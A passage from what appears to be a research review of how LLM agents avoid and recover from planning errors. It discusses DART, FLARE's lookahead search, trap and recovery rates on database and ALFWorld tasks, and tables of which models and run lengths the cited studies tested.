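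These results depend on a lot of human preparation. People had defined the parts of each task, their inputs and outputs, and the effects that the system could reverse. Each failure also produced a visible signal at the step where it occurred, so DART didn't have to notice a hidden problem or trace it to its source. The fallback isn't always safe, although Yang and colleagues describe it that way, because rerunning the Lisbon trip from the start would mean paying for another hotel room.

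### Looking ahead instead of going back

If repair is so difficult, it may be better to avoid committing to a bad choice. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that language models tend to pick whichever next step looks best on its own. They prove that this can lead to arbitrarily bad results, because whenever option A looks better than option B at the first step, one can construct a task in which only B leads to a reward. Keeping several promising options open doesn't help if the search still ranks them by how they look now, because enough attractive bad options can crowd out the good one.

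Before each action, FLARE simulates several possible continuations, typically three steps long. A model compares their outcomes, and FLARE uses the comparison to revise the ratings of the actions that led to them. The agent then takes only the next action and repeats the process, so it never commits to a whole plan.

Wang and colleagues tested the method mainly on questions that require following a chain of links through a database of facts. On these questions, a first step can look good but lead away from the answer.

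| | Fell into a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Several options kept open (beam search) | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Lookahead helped agents both avoid mistakes and recover from them, but even FLARE failed to recover from about 70% of first errors. In another experiment, the researchers chose the first step for the agent. The strategies did about equally well after a correct first step, but all of them, including simple lookahead, failed when the first step was a trap. On these tasks, avoiding the early mistake therefore mattered much more than being able to repair it. FLARE also did better than the other strategies when all used the same total number of tokens, so its advantage doesn't come only from more computation.

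The database tasks suit this approach unusually well, because the agent can look up exactly where each step would lead. In ALFWorld, where the agent can't do this, FLARE raised success from 61.3% to 77.8%. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without FLARE's search.

Simulating the future would help the Lisbon agent only so far, because simulation can't show which flights have seats. But the agent could search for flights, which is free and changes nothing, before booking the hotel, which can't be reversed. An agent that made such checks before any irreversible action would avoid the problem without having to predict anything. It would still need to be able to repair its plan if, say, the airline later canceled the flight.

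### Strong models and distant errors

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and most of the runs were fairly short.

| System | Most recent models tested | Length of runs |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent-R* | Llama-3.1-8B | at most 100 rounds |
| ReTRAIL | Qwen3-4B | at most 60 model calls |
| *Verify-Backtrack Loop* | Qwen3.5-9B, DeepSeek-V3.2 | at most 60 steps |
| BeliefWeaver | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 19 further steps on average |
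| Two-speed design | GPT-5 | about 55 steps |
| *AgentRewind* | GPT-5.4 | about 50 recorded events on average without rewinding |

AgentRewind comes closest to testing capable models on long tasks. Zhuang and colleagues also recorded runs that averaged more than 300 events, but those runs used other models, such as GLM-5.1, without the rewind command. For the models of autumn 2026, the best evidence that an aid improves recovery comes from LEAF-Lite, which is only written advice.

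The main results of these studies also don't show how recovery changes with the number of steps between a mistake and its discovery. The closest evidence is from Ye and colleagues, who found that the benefit of rewinding within an attempt grew from 1.3 points on short tasks to 7.8 on long ones. But an agent also has more chances on a long task to make mistakes it notices at once, so the larger benefit doesn't establish that ReTRAIL traced failures to distant decisions. The existing systems save checkpoints, so researchers could measure this by planting a mistake and recording how far back the agent goes.
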